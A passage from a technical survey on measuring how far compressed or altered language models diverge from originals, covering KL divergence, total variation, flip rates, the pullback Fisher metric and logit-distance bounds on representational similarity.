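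Mismatches at low probabilities can dominate KL divergence, which is a problem when the smallest probabilities are mostly noise. Partly for this reason, *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. It also proves that merging tokens into broader answers can never increase either measure. For example, if one model prefers "yes" and the other "Yes", the total variation between their token distributions may be large, but it can fall to zero once the two spellings count as one answer.

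Storage also affects KL. A full distribution for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, takes about 485 kilobytes per position. For some of its measurements, *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept only each model's 60 most probable tokens. KL would have been infinite when a token on the first model's list was missing from the second's, so the paper set that token's log probability in the second model to −10. A token with probability 0.1 in the first model then adds 0.1 × (ln 0.1 + 10) = 0.77 nats. With −20, it would add 1.77 nats, so the resulting KL partly depends on an arbitrary constant. Felicio avoided this by keeping the 64 most probable tokens and adding the probabilities of the rest into one remainder, which typically lowered KL by only 0.3% and total variation by 0.1%.

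### Averaging over a text

Researchers usually compare two models on a text by using teacher forcing, calculating a measure at every position and taking the mean. One such mean is the flip rate, the share of positions at which the models rank different tokens first. Adding up the values instead of averaging them leads to measures on whole texts.

If a text had only two positions, matching the first two rows of the table, the mean KL would be 0.114 nats, the mean total variation 0.16 and the flip rate 50%. Nearly all of the KL would come from the position that did not flip. Whether mean KL and mean total variation can indicate how often flips occur therefore depends on how the differences between real models are distributed over many positions, which has to be measured.

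### Compressed models and steady accuracy

Compressed models provide the cleanest evidence because developers want them to behave exactly like the originals while using less memory and computation. One compression method is quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. A simple 4-bit version divides the weights into groups of, say, 128 and rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values between the group's minimum and maximum. Another method is pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero.

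Developers used to judge a compressed copy mainly by its accuracy on benchmarks. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed that this hides many changes in individual answers. They tested six quantisation methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original, but with five of the methods many answers changed between right and wrong, up to 13.6% of them. Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips. We call them score changes here, because a flip as defined above concerns the top-ranked token, regardless of which answer is right. Score changes exclude moves from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the count by 43% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions.

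Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a wrong answer to a four-option question has only one right option to move to. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between the two most probable options. For Llama-2 70B on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so small disturbances changed wrong answers more easily. In a 4-bit copy, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed. If 600 of 1,000 answers were originally right, about 30 of them would change, along with about 53 of the 400 wrong answers. If nearly half of those 53 became right, accuracy would fall by only about half a point.

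Two models can be equally accurate and still behave very differently. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if two models both score 60%, the share of questions that both get right could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. In practice, copies of the same model overlap far more than this minimum, but they still differ noticeably. Khan and T (2026) found in *One Model, Two Precisions* that 6-bit and 8-bit copies of a small Qwen3 model chose different options on 15.8% of 8,398 questions, although their accuracies were 49.8% and 49.5%.

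Some of the differences between a model and its compressed version would occur without compression. Computers round the results of additions, so performing the same additions in a different order can slightly change a model's logits. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran an unaltered Llama-3.1 8B twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its scores changed. Using different software, different hardware or fewer processors changed 2.4% to 2.8% of them. Researchers should therefore compare any difference they measure with the difference between two runs of the same model.

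Compressing a model to 8 bits can affect its choices as little as changing software does. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared three small models with their 8-bit copies on 307,900 decisions. The copies made the same top choice about 99% of the time. Between 948 and 1,240 decisions changed from wrong to right and a similar number from right to wrong, so accuracy moved by at most 0.018 points. In a smaller check on the largest of the three models, switching only the software changed 0.83% of top choices, as did switching only the precision. Khan and T found a larger effect in their smallest model, with 5.0% of answers changing between the 16-bit and 8-bit versions. That model got only half its questions right, so more of its choices may have been near-ties that a small change could flip.

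### Total variation as a count of changed decisions

Felicio measured how divergence relates to flips in 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. There were nine kinds of alteration: three methods of quantising weights, three of pruning, quantising the cache that attention uses, removing layers, and adding random noise to the weights. The five collections of test texts covered mathematics problems, exam questions, a partly Portuguese mixture of the two, and two sets based on Wikipedia. For four of the collections, the original model generated the text by greedy decoding, and Felicio scored both the original and the copy on it by teacher forcing. The other collection used actual Wikipedia text.

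Felicio found, without fitting any constant, that the flip rate was close to the mean total variation. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95% of copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. So a mean total variation of 0.04 implies that the top-ranked token changed at roughly 4% of positions.

Total variation doesn't have to equal the flip rate, and the general bound from the margin argument allows several times more flips than compression produces. A simplified case shows why total variation and the flip rate are still similar. Suppose only two tokens compete at each position, and let g be the gap between their logits. Compression shifts every gap by a small amount d, upwards at half of the positions and downwards at the other half. Suppose also that the gaps are spread evenly, so that each unit of g contains a share r of all positions.

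- A position flips if its gap is smaller than d and the shift is downwards, so the flip rate is r × d × ½.
- Total variation at one position is about d times the product of the two tokens' probabilities. Adding this up over all gaps gives r × d × ½ as well, because the area under that product, as g runs from zero to infinity, is exactly ½.

Real texts differ from this case in two ways whose effects roughly cancel. Large gaps are rarer than small ones, which raises the number of flips per unit of total variation, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Felicio also calculated the ratios expected if compression simply added independent random noise to the logits, and these differed from the measured ratios by about 4% on average.

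The ratio applies only when both quantities are measured at the same positions and over the same set of tokens. Qamar and colleagues report a 4-bit copy of Teuken-7B whose total variation from the original was 0.56. Only 4.84% of its answers changed score, and its accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7%. They measured total variation over the whole vocabulary right after the prompt, but scored answers by comparing the likelihoods of the listed options, so much of the shifted probability may have gone to tokens that didn't affect that comparison. Two small models in the same study answered "true" to every question in one benchmark, so compression never changed an answer however much it altered the probabilities.

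### Why KL needs a different conversion for each text

On any one text collection, flips grew roughly with the square root of KL. This is because KL grows roughly with the square of a small shift in the logits. For two tokens with equal logits, shifting the gap between them by 0.1 gives a KL of 0.00125 nats, and shifting it by 0.2 gives 0.0050, four times as much. But doubling the shift only doubles the range of gaps it can reverse, so the number of flips roughly doubles. To halve the flips, a developer therefore has to cut KL to about a quarter.

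Felicio found this pattern in models that developers had trained to tolerate 4-bit weights. Their KL from the original was 29% to 57% of what ordinary 4-bit quantisation produced, but their flip rate was 55% to 77% as high, close to the square roots of the KL ratios (0.54 and 0.75). Judging this training by KL alone would overestimate how many flips it prevented.

The flip rate grew roughly as the square root of KL up to about 0.25 nats, with fitted exponents averaging 0.53 on mathematics and 0.48 on actual Wikipedia text. Above 0.25 nats, it grew faster than the square-root rule predicts. With 2-bit weights, KL reached 8 to 18 nats and nearly every decision flipped, so the flip rate had almost no room to grow.

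The main difficulty is that flips per unit of √KL ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts. A KL of 0.01 nats could therefore mean that 1.3% of top-ranked tokens changed, or 5.7%. Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over positions before taking the square root. Suppose two texts have 100 positions each, and the flip chance at each position is half the square root of its KL, which is close to what Felicio measured.

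| | KL at each position | Mean KL | Expected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with evenly spread differences | 0.01 at all 100 | 0.01 | 100 × 0.05 = 5 |
| Text with concentrated differences | 0.25 at 4, zero at 96 | 0.01 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 |

Mathematics solutions resemble the second text, since most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. Ordinary prose is closer to the first. Total variation can be averaged over positions without this problem because it grows in proportion to the shift, as the flips do.

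For two copies of the same model tested on the same text, the choice of measure hardly matters. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. Within one model and text collection, KL was lower for the copy with more flips in only 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and collections, this happened in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. Published reports usually give KL, but it is least reliable for comparing values from different reports, which readers often do.

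### Tests on code and on new models

To check whether the patterns held on new data, Felicio wrote down predictions before testing the copies on Python code written by eight models from the original study. Two predictions held for all eight models: flips still grew roughly with the square root of KL, and the ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05.

The three predictions about converting KL to flips did much worse. The first was that, at a given KL, every kind of compression would produce the same number of flips to within 5.5%. It failed for all eight models, with errors of up to 43%. The 5.5% limit was strict, and most of the original data would also have failed it, but typical errors were still three times larger on code than in the original data. Of the other two predictions, one failed for four of the eight models and the other for five. On code, some kinds of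 pruning spread their divergence more evenly over the tokens than other methods did, so they caused more flips at the same KL. The methods differed much less when compared at the same total variation, with a median difference of 2.7% rather than 7.5%.

The main study simulated compression, but a second test on three new models included compressed versions that people actually run. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed within its earlier range for 37 of 38 compressed versions. On code, however, the typical ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the limit of 0.99 that Felicio had set in advance. Total variation is a good but inexact estimate of the flip rate, so counting flips directly is better whenever both models are available. Counting requires some care with numerical precision, because in the 16-bit format that most models use, the two highest logits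 were exactly equal at about 1% of positions, and these ties can make up most of the count when the models barely differ.

The pattern also held for some separately trained models. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them, which speeds up generation. Felicio tested 20 such pairs, each from a single model family. Total variation predicted the flip rate with an average error of 3.6%, compared with 12.5% for KL even after KL was calibrated on the same task.

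Felicio did not test fine-tuning in general, and warns against assuming that the ratio carries over to it. The explanation for a ratio near one applies to changes that affect the logits much like random noise, whereas fine-tuning deliberately raises or lowers the logits of particular tokens.

### How far a model moved, and whether it got better

All four measures ignore which answers are correct. To see what they leave out, let c be the share of questions whose score changed, and w the share of those changes that went from right to wrong. The loss of accuracy is then

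c × w − c × (1 − w) = c × (2w − 1).

The first factor is the size of the change, and the second is its direction. If half of the changes are for the worse, accuracy stays the same no matter how many there are. The table applies this to four of Kübler and colleagues' runs of Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 questions. The last column is calculated from the formula. The original model scored 42.43%.

| Version | Accuracy | Scores changed | Share of changes for the worse |
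|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, run again | 42.45% | 1.31% | 49% |
| 8-bit model | 42.48% | 8.71% | 50% |
| 8-bit attention and cache | 41.65% | 9.03% | 54% |
| 4-bit weights | 40.70% | 12.63% | 57% |

The two 8-bit versions changed almost the same number of scores, but only the 8-bit attention version became less accurate. Kübler and colleagues detect such losses with a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose score changed and checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. For the 8-bit attention version, a split this uneven between losses and gains would arise by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. Kübler and colleagues criticise Dutta and colleagues for treating a change in 5% of scores as a sign of damage, since the harmless 8-bit model also exceeds that threshold.

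In an even starker example from Felicio, two pruning methods changed Gemma-3-4B's next-token distributions on mathematics problems by the same KL divergence, 0.10 nats, with nearly the same flip rate. But one method lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

Nikolić and colleagues tested whether KL can be used to rank compressed copies by quality, using 28 copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on benchmarks that included coding, mathematics and following instructions. Across all copies, those with higher KL tended to have lower average scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the copies closest to the original, which people would usually choose between, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant. Thirteen other versions of the measurement, including some that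 used longer texts or the rate of top-token agreement, gave similar results.

Among these near-original copies, KL still correlated with the number of score changes (0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral), but only weakly with the share of changes that were improvements (−0.14 and −0.41). Nikolić and colleagues describe KL as measuring displacement rather than direction.

The correlation is missing partly because the researchers set the group's boundary at a KL below which the correlation was not significant. They repeated the analysis on all copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and again found only weak correlations (−0.07 and −0.23). But restricting the range of scores weakens almost any correlation, and each group had only 16 to 22 copies. The safest conclusion is probably that KL can't reliably rank good copies, though it may still be related to their quality.

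Divergence on a single question is no better at predicting which model answers it correctly. Nikolić and colleagues took coding problems that exactly one of two compressed copies of a model solved, and for each problem picked the copy with the lower KL divergence from the original. Across five pairs of copies, this method picked the copy that had solved the problem 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

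Khan and T asked whether disagreement with a lower-precision copy indicates that an answer is wrong. They scored each answer by how strongly the copy disagreed with it. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 68.4% of the time. The model's own uncertainty, calculated from its probabilities for the options, did about as well (68.2%) and doesn't require a second copy. This fits the explanation based on margins, since compression mostly changes answers the model was already unsure about.

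If one compressed copy has a KL of 0.02 nats from the original and another has 0.04 on the same text, a developer can expect the second to change more top-ranked tokens there, but can't infer that it is the worse model. A very large KL is still a good warning that compression has damaged the model, because large random errors rarely improve one. But a fine-tuned model is meant to behave differently from its base model, so a large KL between them could mean that the training worked, did harm, or both.

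## How hidden distance and output divergence are related mathematically

Euclidean distance between hidden vectors weights every direction equally, but a model's output may depend strongly on some directions and not at all on others. If we know the layers that follow, we can weight each direction by its effect on the output, and the weighted distance approximates the KL divergence that a small change in the hidden vector produces. The reverse inference is harder, and a small KL divergence between outputs is usually not enough to show that the hidden vectors are similar.

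### From the final vector to the output

Call the final hidden vector λ, and call the last matrix's weights for token i its unembedding vector, w(i). If the final vector changes by Δ, each logit changes by w(i)·Δ. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, start from an exact formula for the resulting KL:

KL = A(λ + Δ) − A(λ) − w̄·Δ

Here A is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and w̄ is the average unembedding vector, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The slope of A at λ is exactly w̄, so the first-order terms cancel. For small Δ this leaves half the curvature of A, which is the covariance matrix H of the unembedding vectors under the predicted distribution:

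KL ≈ ½ Δ'HΔ

The apostrophe marks a transpose. Δ'HΔ is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability, so KL is about half that variance.

In the earlier vocabulary of "yes", "no" and "maybe", with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, raising the logit of "yes" by 0.1 gives a variance of 0.1² × 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.0022. The KL is therefore about 0.0011 nats, which matches the exact value to two figures. Raising the logit of "maybe" by 0.1 gives a KL of only 0.0004 nats. Raising all three logits by 0.1 gives a KL of zero, because the probabilities stay the same.

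Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives the same matrix and notes a limit on its rank, which is the number of independent directions that can affect the output. The rank can't exceed either the width of the final vector or the number of tokens minus one. The toy model from earlier has two tokens, so only one direction can affect its output.

### Carrying the measure back to an earlier layer

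Now change a hidden vector h at some earlier layer by a small amount d. The Jacobian J is the matrix that records how much each coordinate of the final vector changes per unit change in each coordinate of h. The final vector therefore changes by about Jd, and substituting this for Δ gives

KL ≈ ½ d'Gd, with G = J'HJ.

G is called the pullback Fisher metric because it pulls the Fisher information of the output distribution back through the layers. Fisher information is a standard measure of how distinguishable nearby distributions are. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that the curvature of the layers adds no further second-order term. Such a term would be multiplied by the slope of KL at d = 0, which is zero because KL has its minimum there.

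A direction that doesn't change the output to first order gets a weight of zero. In the toy model, the logit of A minus the logit of B is 50 times the first coordinate, so at h = (0.1, 5) the only nonzero entry of G is

50² × 0.9933 × 0.0067 = 16.6,

in the position for the first coordinate. Moving the second coordinate from 5 to −5 gives d'Gd = 0, which is right, although the Euclidean distance is 10. Strictly speaking, G therefore gives only a pseudometric.

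G also solves the problem of invertible reparameterisation. If we replace h with Qh and let the next layer undo the change, d becomes Qd and J becomes JQ⁻¹, so the Q's cancel and d'Gd keeps its value. In the rescaled toy model, where the first coordinate is 100 times larger and the last layer multiplies it by 0.5, a move of −0.2 becomes −20 and the entry of G falls from 16.6 to 0.00166. Both versions give ½ × 0.66 = 0.33 nats. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) applied random invertible changes of this kind to real models. Agreement measured from hidden vectors degraded steadily, while agreement measured from outputs stayed constant to machine precision.

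### How quickly the approximation fails

The move from (0.1, 5) to (−0.1, 5) reverses the prediction. Its approximate KL is 0.33 nats, but the exact KL is 4.93 nats, about 15 times as much. The table shows how the error grows with the size of the move.

| Change in first coordinate | Probability of A afterwards | ½ d'Gd | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.002 | 0.993 | 0.000033 | 0.000034 |
| −0.02 | 0.982 | 0.0033 | 0.0047 |
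| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.653 |
| −0.2 | 0.007 | 0.33 | 4.93 |

The approximation fails because G changes as the vector moves. When A has probability 0.993, the variance factor p(1 − p) is 0.0066. Halfway through the largest move, both tokens have probability 0.5 and the factor is 0.25, about 38 times higher. G computed at the start doesn't reflect this increase in sensitivity. The plateaus researchers found inside language models pose a similar problem, because a vector can sit in a flat region near a sharp boundary.

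For the final layer, we can correct the error by integrating along the straight path from λ to λ + Δ:

KL = ∫ (1 − t) Δ'H(t)Δ dt, for t from 0 to 1,

where H(t) is the covariance matrix at the point λ + tΔ. In the toy example this gives exactly 4.93. But it requires the predictions all along the path, including the end, and once we have the prediction at the end we can calculate KL directly.

A weaker guarantee holds for moves of any size. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) proves that the Fisher–Rao distance between two output distributions is at most a constant times the Euclidean distance between the final vectors. The Fisher–Rao distance is the length of the shortest path between the distributions when KL sets the local scale. In the toy model the constant is 25, half the distance between the two unembedding vectors, so the bound for a move of 0.2 is 5. This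 bound is uninformative because no two distributions are more than π apart on this scale. There is also no matching lower bound, since a move of 10 in the second coordinate leaves the output unchanged.

### Tests on language models

Picozzi checked the small-change formula on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For each of 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, Picozzi computed G, made a small change to a hidden vector and measured the resulting KL. The predictions used no fitted constant, and the ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

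Picozzi also tested larger changes by removing features one at a time from the hidden vectors of a 410-million-parameter model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden vector into a sum of features. Over 303 removals, the KL predicted from G had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual KL. The strength of the removed feature, which takes no account of later layers, had a rank correlation of 0.896. Strength alone ranked the removals fairly well, perhaps because the features varied widely in strength.

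The weights in G are very uneven. Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for the smallest GPT-2 and compared it with the closest metric that weights all directions equally. The difference was more than 97% as large as G at every layer they studied. The effective number of directions was roughly 15 to 130 of the 768 available (2% to 17%). In the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters, it was fewer than about eight of 4,096 (0.2%). However, they had to approximate G for these larger models with at most 50 directions, so they couldn't have detected a much more even spread.

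Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, tested the unevenness of the weights by moving hidden vectors the same distance in high-weight and low-weight directions. At almost every layer, the KL divergence between the original and changed outputs was orders of magnitude larger for the high-weight directions. They report that this gap usually widened in layers closer to the output, whereas Wang and colleagues and Picozzi found the weights less uneven in later layers. The studies summarised the unevenness differently, so the findings may be compatible.

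These weights are useful for steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden vector to change what the model writes. Wang and colleagues steered models towards a different verb form, such as "runs" instead of "run", and measured the KL this caused among unrelated tokens. In GPT-2, ordinary steering, which treats all directions equally, caused 1.3 times as much unwanted KL as steering based on G for the same change in verb form. The ratio was 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B (all three are medians). In the two larger models, the advantage of steering based on G was no longer significant at the deepest layers tested.

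Like KL itself, G doesn't measure whether a change improves the model. To second order, moving by d or −d produces the same KL, but one may make the correct next token more likely and the other less likely. Mudarisov and colleagues found that, for small changes, the loss on the actual next token depended mainly on the first-order slope, and ½ d'Gd predicted it poorly. The same expression predicted KL from the model's original output well once the changes were large enough to measure reliably.

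### Distances between real inputs

Most comparisons involve two real inputs or two real models, whose vectors rarely differ by only a tiny amount. *Prompt Geometry* measured how much this matters for input embeddings, using 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and 50 variants of each message with a single token replaced. For pairs of versions of the same message, it compared several distances with the KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions, averaged over both directions. The table gives the mean rank correlations.

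| Distance between the embedded prompts | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher metric at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher metric averaged over both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher metric added up along the path, in five steps | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Replacing even one token is too large a change for a metric computed at a single point to measure accurately. The Fisher length of a typical replacement was about 1.6 times higher near the middle of the path than at its ends in Qwen3, and about four times higher in GPT-2. A metric computed from the original message alone predicted the effect of an edit no better than Euclidean distance on Qwen3 (0.22 against 0.21), but it did better on GPT-2 (0.35 against 0.06).

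Replacing "you" with "Vous" in the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down" made Qwen3 reply in French. This was the most disruptive of the 50 edits. It ranked second by the path-based distance, 26th by the metric at the original message, and 32nd by Euclidean distance.

Computing the path-based distance took six specialised passes through the model for each pair, whereas measuring KL takes one ordinary pass per prompt. The result is good evidence that the mathematics describes real models, but using the path-based distance doesn't reduce the computation needed to measure behaviour.

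### Applying the metric to two models

All these tests keep the upper layers fixed, whereas fine-tuning can change them. If the base model has final vector λ and last matrix W, and the fine-tuned model has λ* and W*, the change in the logits is

W*λ* − Wλ = W(λ* − λ) + (W* − W)λ*.

KL is still about half the variance of the total logit change when that change is small. But the base model's metric covers only the first term, which comes from the vector's movement. The two earlier toy models, which multiply the same first coordinate by 50 and −50, have zero hidden distance under any metric, but their KL at (0.1, 5) is 4.93 nats. For a vector deeper inside the model, the second term includes changes to all the layers above it.

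Mudarisov and colleagues came closest to applying the metric to two models. They compressed a teacher model into a student and trained the student to match the teacher's outputs. In some runs they added a penalty on differences between the hidden vectors, weighted by the teacher's metric. The penalty improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in 9 of 14 settings with one standard training objective and 10 of 14 with another. With ordinary KL training, it helped in 8 of 14 but made average perplexity worse. Weighting by G is therefore a reasonable way to decide which hidden differences to reduce, but it doesn't reliably produce a better student.

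Comparing distances within each model avoids this problem, because it doesn't require subtracting one model's vectors from another's. For each of ten models, Picozzi computed the Fisher–Rao distance between the model's predictions for every pair of texts in a collection, then compared how the models ranked the pairs. The mean rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between mid-layer hidden vectors. The method works even if the models have different vocabularies. But it measures whether texts with similar predictions in one model also have similar predictions in the other, not whether the two models make the same predictions. Pairs of models with the same vocabulary had correlations of 0.76 to 0.83, even though the median distance between their predictions, calculated from the square roots of the probabilities, was 0.30 to 0.71 out of a maximum of 1.41.

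### Vectors that become more alike as predictions diverge

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) show how misleading cosine distance can be within a single model. They used pairs of sentences that contain the same word in different senses, such as "bank" meaning a riverbank or a financial institution. At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two hidden vectors. They also applied the model's final matrix to each vector (the logit lens) and calculated the KL divergence between the resulting predictions.

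The table gives their results for words with unrelated meanings. GPT-2's figures are means. For the other two models, the cosine distances are medians and the KL figures are ranks from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), because some KL values in the last layers were infinite.

| Model | Cosine distance in early, middle and late layers | KL in early, middle and late layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 2.1, 10.7, 16.5 |
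| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.14, 0.46, 0.82 (ranks) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.14, 0.53, 0.89 (ranks) |

In all three models, the vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then became more alike, while the predictions continued to diverge. The exception was Qwen's last layer, where the cosine distance rose again. Words whose meanings had drifted apart, such as "mouse" for the animal and the device, showed the same pattern.

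The late-layer vectors still encoded the difference between the two sentences. When Scott and colleagues moved one of these vectors from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the model's ten most probable tokens matched those for the sentence the vector came from. A swap this late is almost certain to work because few layers remain to change the result, but it does confirm that vectors separated by a modest cosine distance can produce very different predictions.

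The pullback metric depends on the Jacobian J, which differs from layer to layer, so a cosine distance of 0.2 may change the output far more in one layer than in another.

The rise in KL is less certain than the fall in cosine distance. The final matrix may decode vectors from early layers inaccurately, because they aren't yet in the form it was trained to use. Scott and colleagues also kept only pairs whose next-token distributions had a KL above 0.5, so selection partly explains the large differences at the end. Some of the differences may have little to do with word senses. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the clue comes after "bank", and these models process text from left to right, so the vector at "bank" can't reflect it. This weakens conclusions about how models represent meaning, but not the finding that the vectors grew more alike while the predictions remained far apart.

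### What identical outputs imply about the final vectors

Suppose instead we know only that two models always give the same probabilities. There is no general answer to whether their hidden vectors must be related at earlier layers, but a theorem answers this for the final layer. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) credits the theorem to Roeder and colleagues.

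Let f(x) be the final vector for input x and g(y) the unembedding vector of token y, and let f* and g* be the same for a second model with the same width and vocabulary. The theorem assumes a diversity condition on the first model: its final vectors must span the whole space, and so must the differences between its unembedding vectors. If the two models give the same distribution for every input, there is then an invertible matrix M such that

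f(x) = M f*(x) for every input x.

The proof uses the fact that equal distributions have equal log ratios of probabilities. The log ratio for tokens y and y₀ is f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] in one model and f*(x)·[g*(y) − g*(y₀)] in the other, so these must be equal for every token y. If the width is m, the diversity condition guarantees that there are m tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. These tokens give m linear equations for the m coordinates of f(x), and solving them gives M.

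The toy model fails the diversity condition. Its two unembedding vectors have only one difference, which can't span two dimensions, so we could replace each hidden vector's second coordinate with its square without affecting any prediction, and no linear map would relate the old and new hidden vectors. Language models usually have far more tokens than coordinates (the smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a width of 768), so they probably satisfy the condition.

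The theorem doesn't guarantee a small hidden distance. M could rotate or stretch the vectors, leaving their Euclidean and cosine distances large even though CCA would give them a perfect score. A perfect CCA score also doesn't guarantee similar outputs. If one model's final vectors were the negatives of the other's and both models had the same unembedding vectors, the CCA score would still be perfect, but the models would prefer opposite tokens.

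### Nearly identical outputs from unrelated vectors

Real models never agree exactly, so it matters whether nearly equal outputs imply a nearly linear relation between the models' hidden vectors. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that a small KL divergence between the outputs doesn't guarantee this. The proof uses models that are very confident in their top token and disagree only about which unlikely tokens rank just below it.

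A simple version has four tokens, "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus", whose unembedding vectors have length r and point 90 degrees apart around a circle. Each input has one right answer, and its final vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as that token's unembedding vector. The first model places the tokens around the circle in the order cat, dog, car, bus, and the second in the order cat, car, dog, bus.

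For an input whose answer is "cat", both models give "cat" a logit of r. The first model gives "dog" 0 and "car" −r, and the second gives "dog" −r and "car" 0. Both models therefore predict "cat" with the same probability, but they assign different probabilities to "dog" and "car".

No linear map relates the two models' final vectors. The vectors for "cat" and "car" point in opposite directions in the first model, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but they are at right angles in the second model. CCA finds a mean correlation of 0.5. Lengthening the unembedding vectors makes both models more confident without changing the final vectors, and gives the following results.

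| Length r | Probability of the right answer | KL between the models | Mean CCA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.0148 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00045 | 0.5 |

KL falls towards zero because it weights the disagreement by the probabilities of "dog" and "car", which also fall towards zero. In the paper's simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced KL from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA correlation never rose above 0.001.

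Such models exist, but training may not produce them. The paper looked for the effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers' final vectors had only two numbers. Two training runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but arranged the classes differently. "Truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one, and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. Their mean CCA correlation was 0.55. So equally good models can have dissimilar vectors, but the KL between these two was about 1.1 nats, which isn't tiny.

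In another test on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar vectors than narrow ones did. Language models are much wider than those networks, so permutations as drastic as this one may be rare in them.

### Logit distance

A measure that guarantees similar vectors has to count disagreements about unlikely tokens. Nielsen and colleagues use logit distance. For each input, they subtract the mean from each model's logits to remove irrelevant overall shifts, then take the Euclidean distance between the two lists. The logit distance D is the square root of the average squared distance over inputs. It is a metric between the distributions of such models, although it can be infinite.

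In the four-token example, the two models' logits differ by r for both "dog" and "car", so D is r√2. As r rises from 3 to 10, D rises from 4.2 to 14.1 while KL falls almost to zero.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that the mean CCA correlation between the final vectors is at least

1 − D²/(mμ),

where m is the width and μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. If D is small compared with this variation, the vectors must be almost linearly related. The four-token example has D² = 2r², m = 2 and μ = r², so the bound is zero at every r and gives no false assurance. They also define a stricter dissimilarity that takes the unembedding vectors into account. Unlike CCA, it is zero only when the two models' distributions are equal, and a small D keeps it small too.

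Logit distance and KL limit each other, but very unequally. KL is never more than D²/2, so a small logit distance guarantees a small KL. In the other direction, Nielsen and colleagues have to assume that both models give every token a probability of at least τ (with τ below one third). Then

D² ≤ (4 ln²τ / τ) × KL.

With τ = 0.00001, ln τ is −11.5 and the multiplier is 4 × 132.5 / 0.00001, or about 53 million. A KL of 0.01 nats would guarantee only that D is below about 730. To guarantee that D is at most 1, KL would have to be below 0.00000002 nats.

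Even this is optimistic for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the smallest probability is at most 0.00001, and it is that high only when all tokens are equally likely. Real models give most tokens far lower probabilities, which makes the multiplier larger. A better proof wouldn't help much, because Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ is nearly the best possible and that Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same problem.

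### Training students on logits instead of KL

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs, usually by minimising KL. Nielsen and colleagues compared this with minimising logit distance, using either squared or absolute differences between logits. They tested both on synthetic points with seven classes, CIFAR-100 photographs with 100 classes, and generated bird images from SUB with 33 classes. None of the experiments used language models.

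| Data | Training objective | Label accuracy | Mean CCA correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | KL | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| | Squared logit differences | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| | Squared logit differences | 49.3% | 0.76 |
| SUB | KL | 93% | 0.42 |
| | Squared logit differences | 92% | 0.99 |

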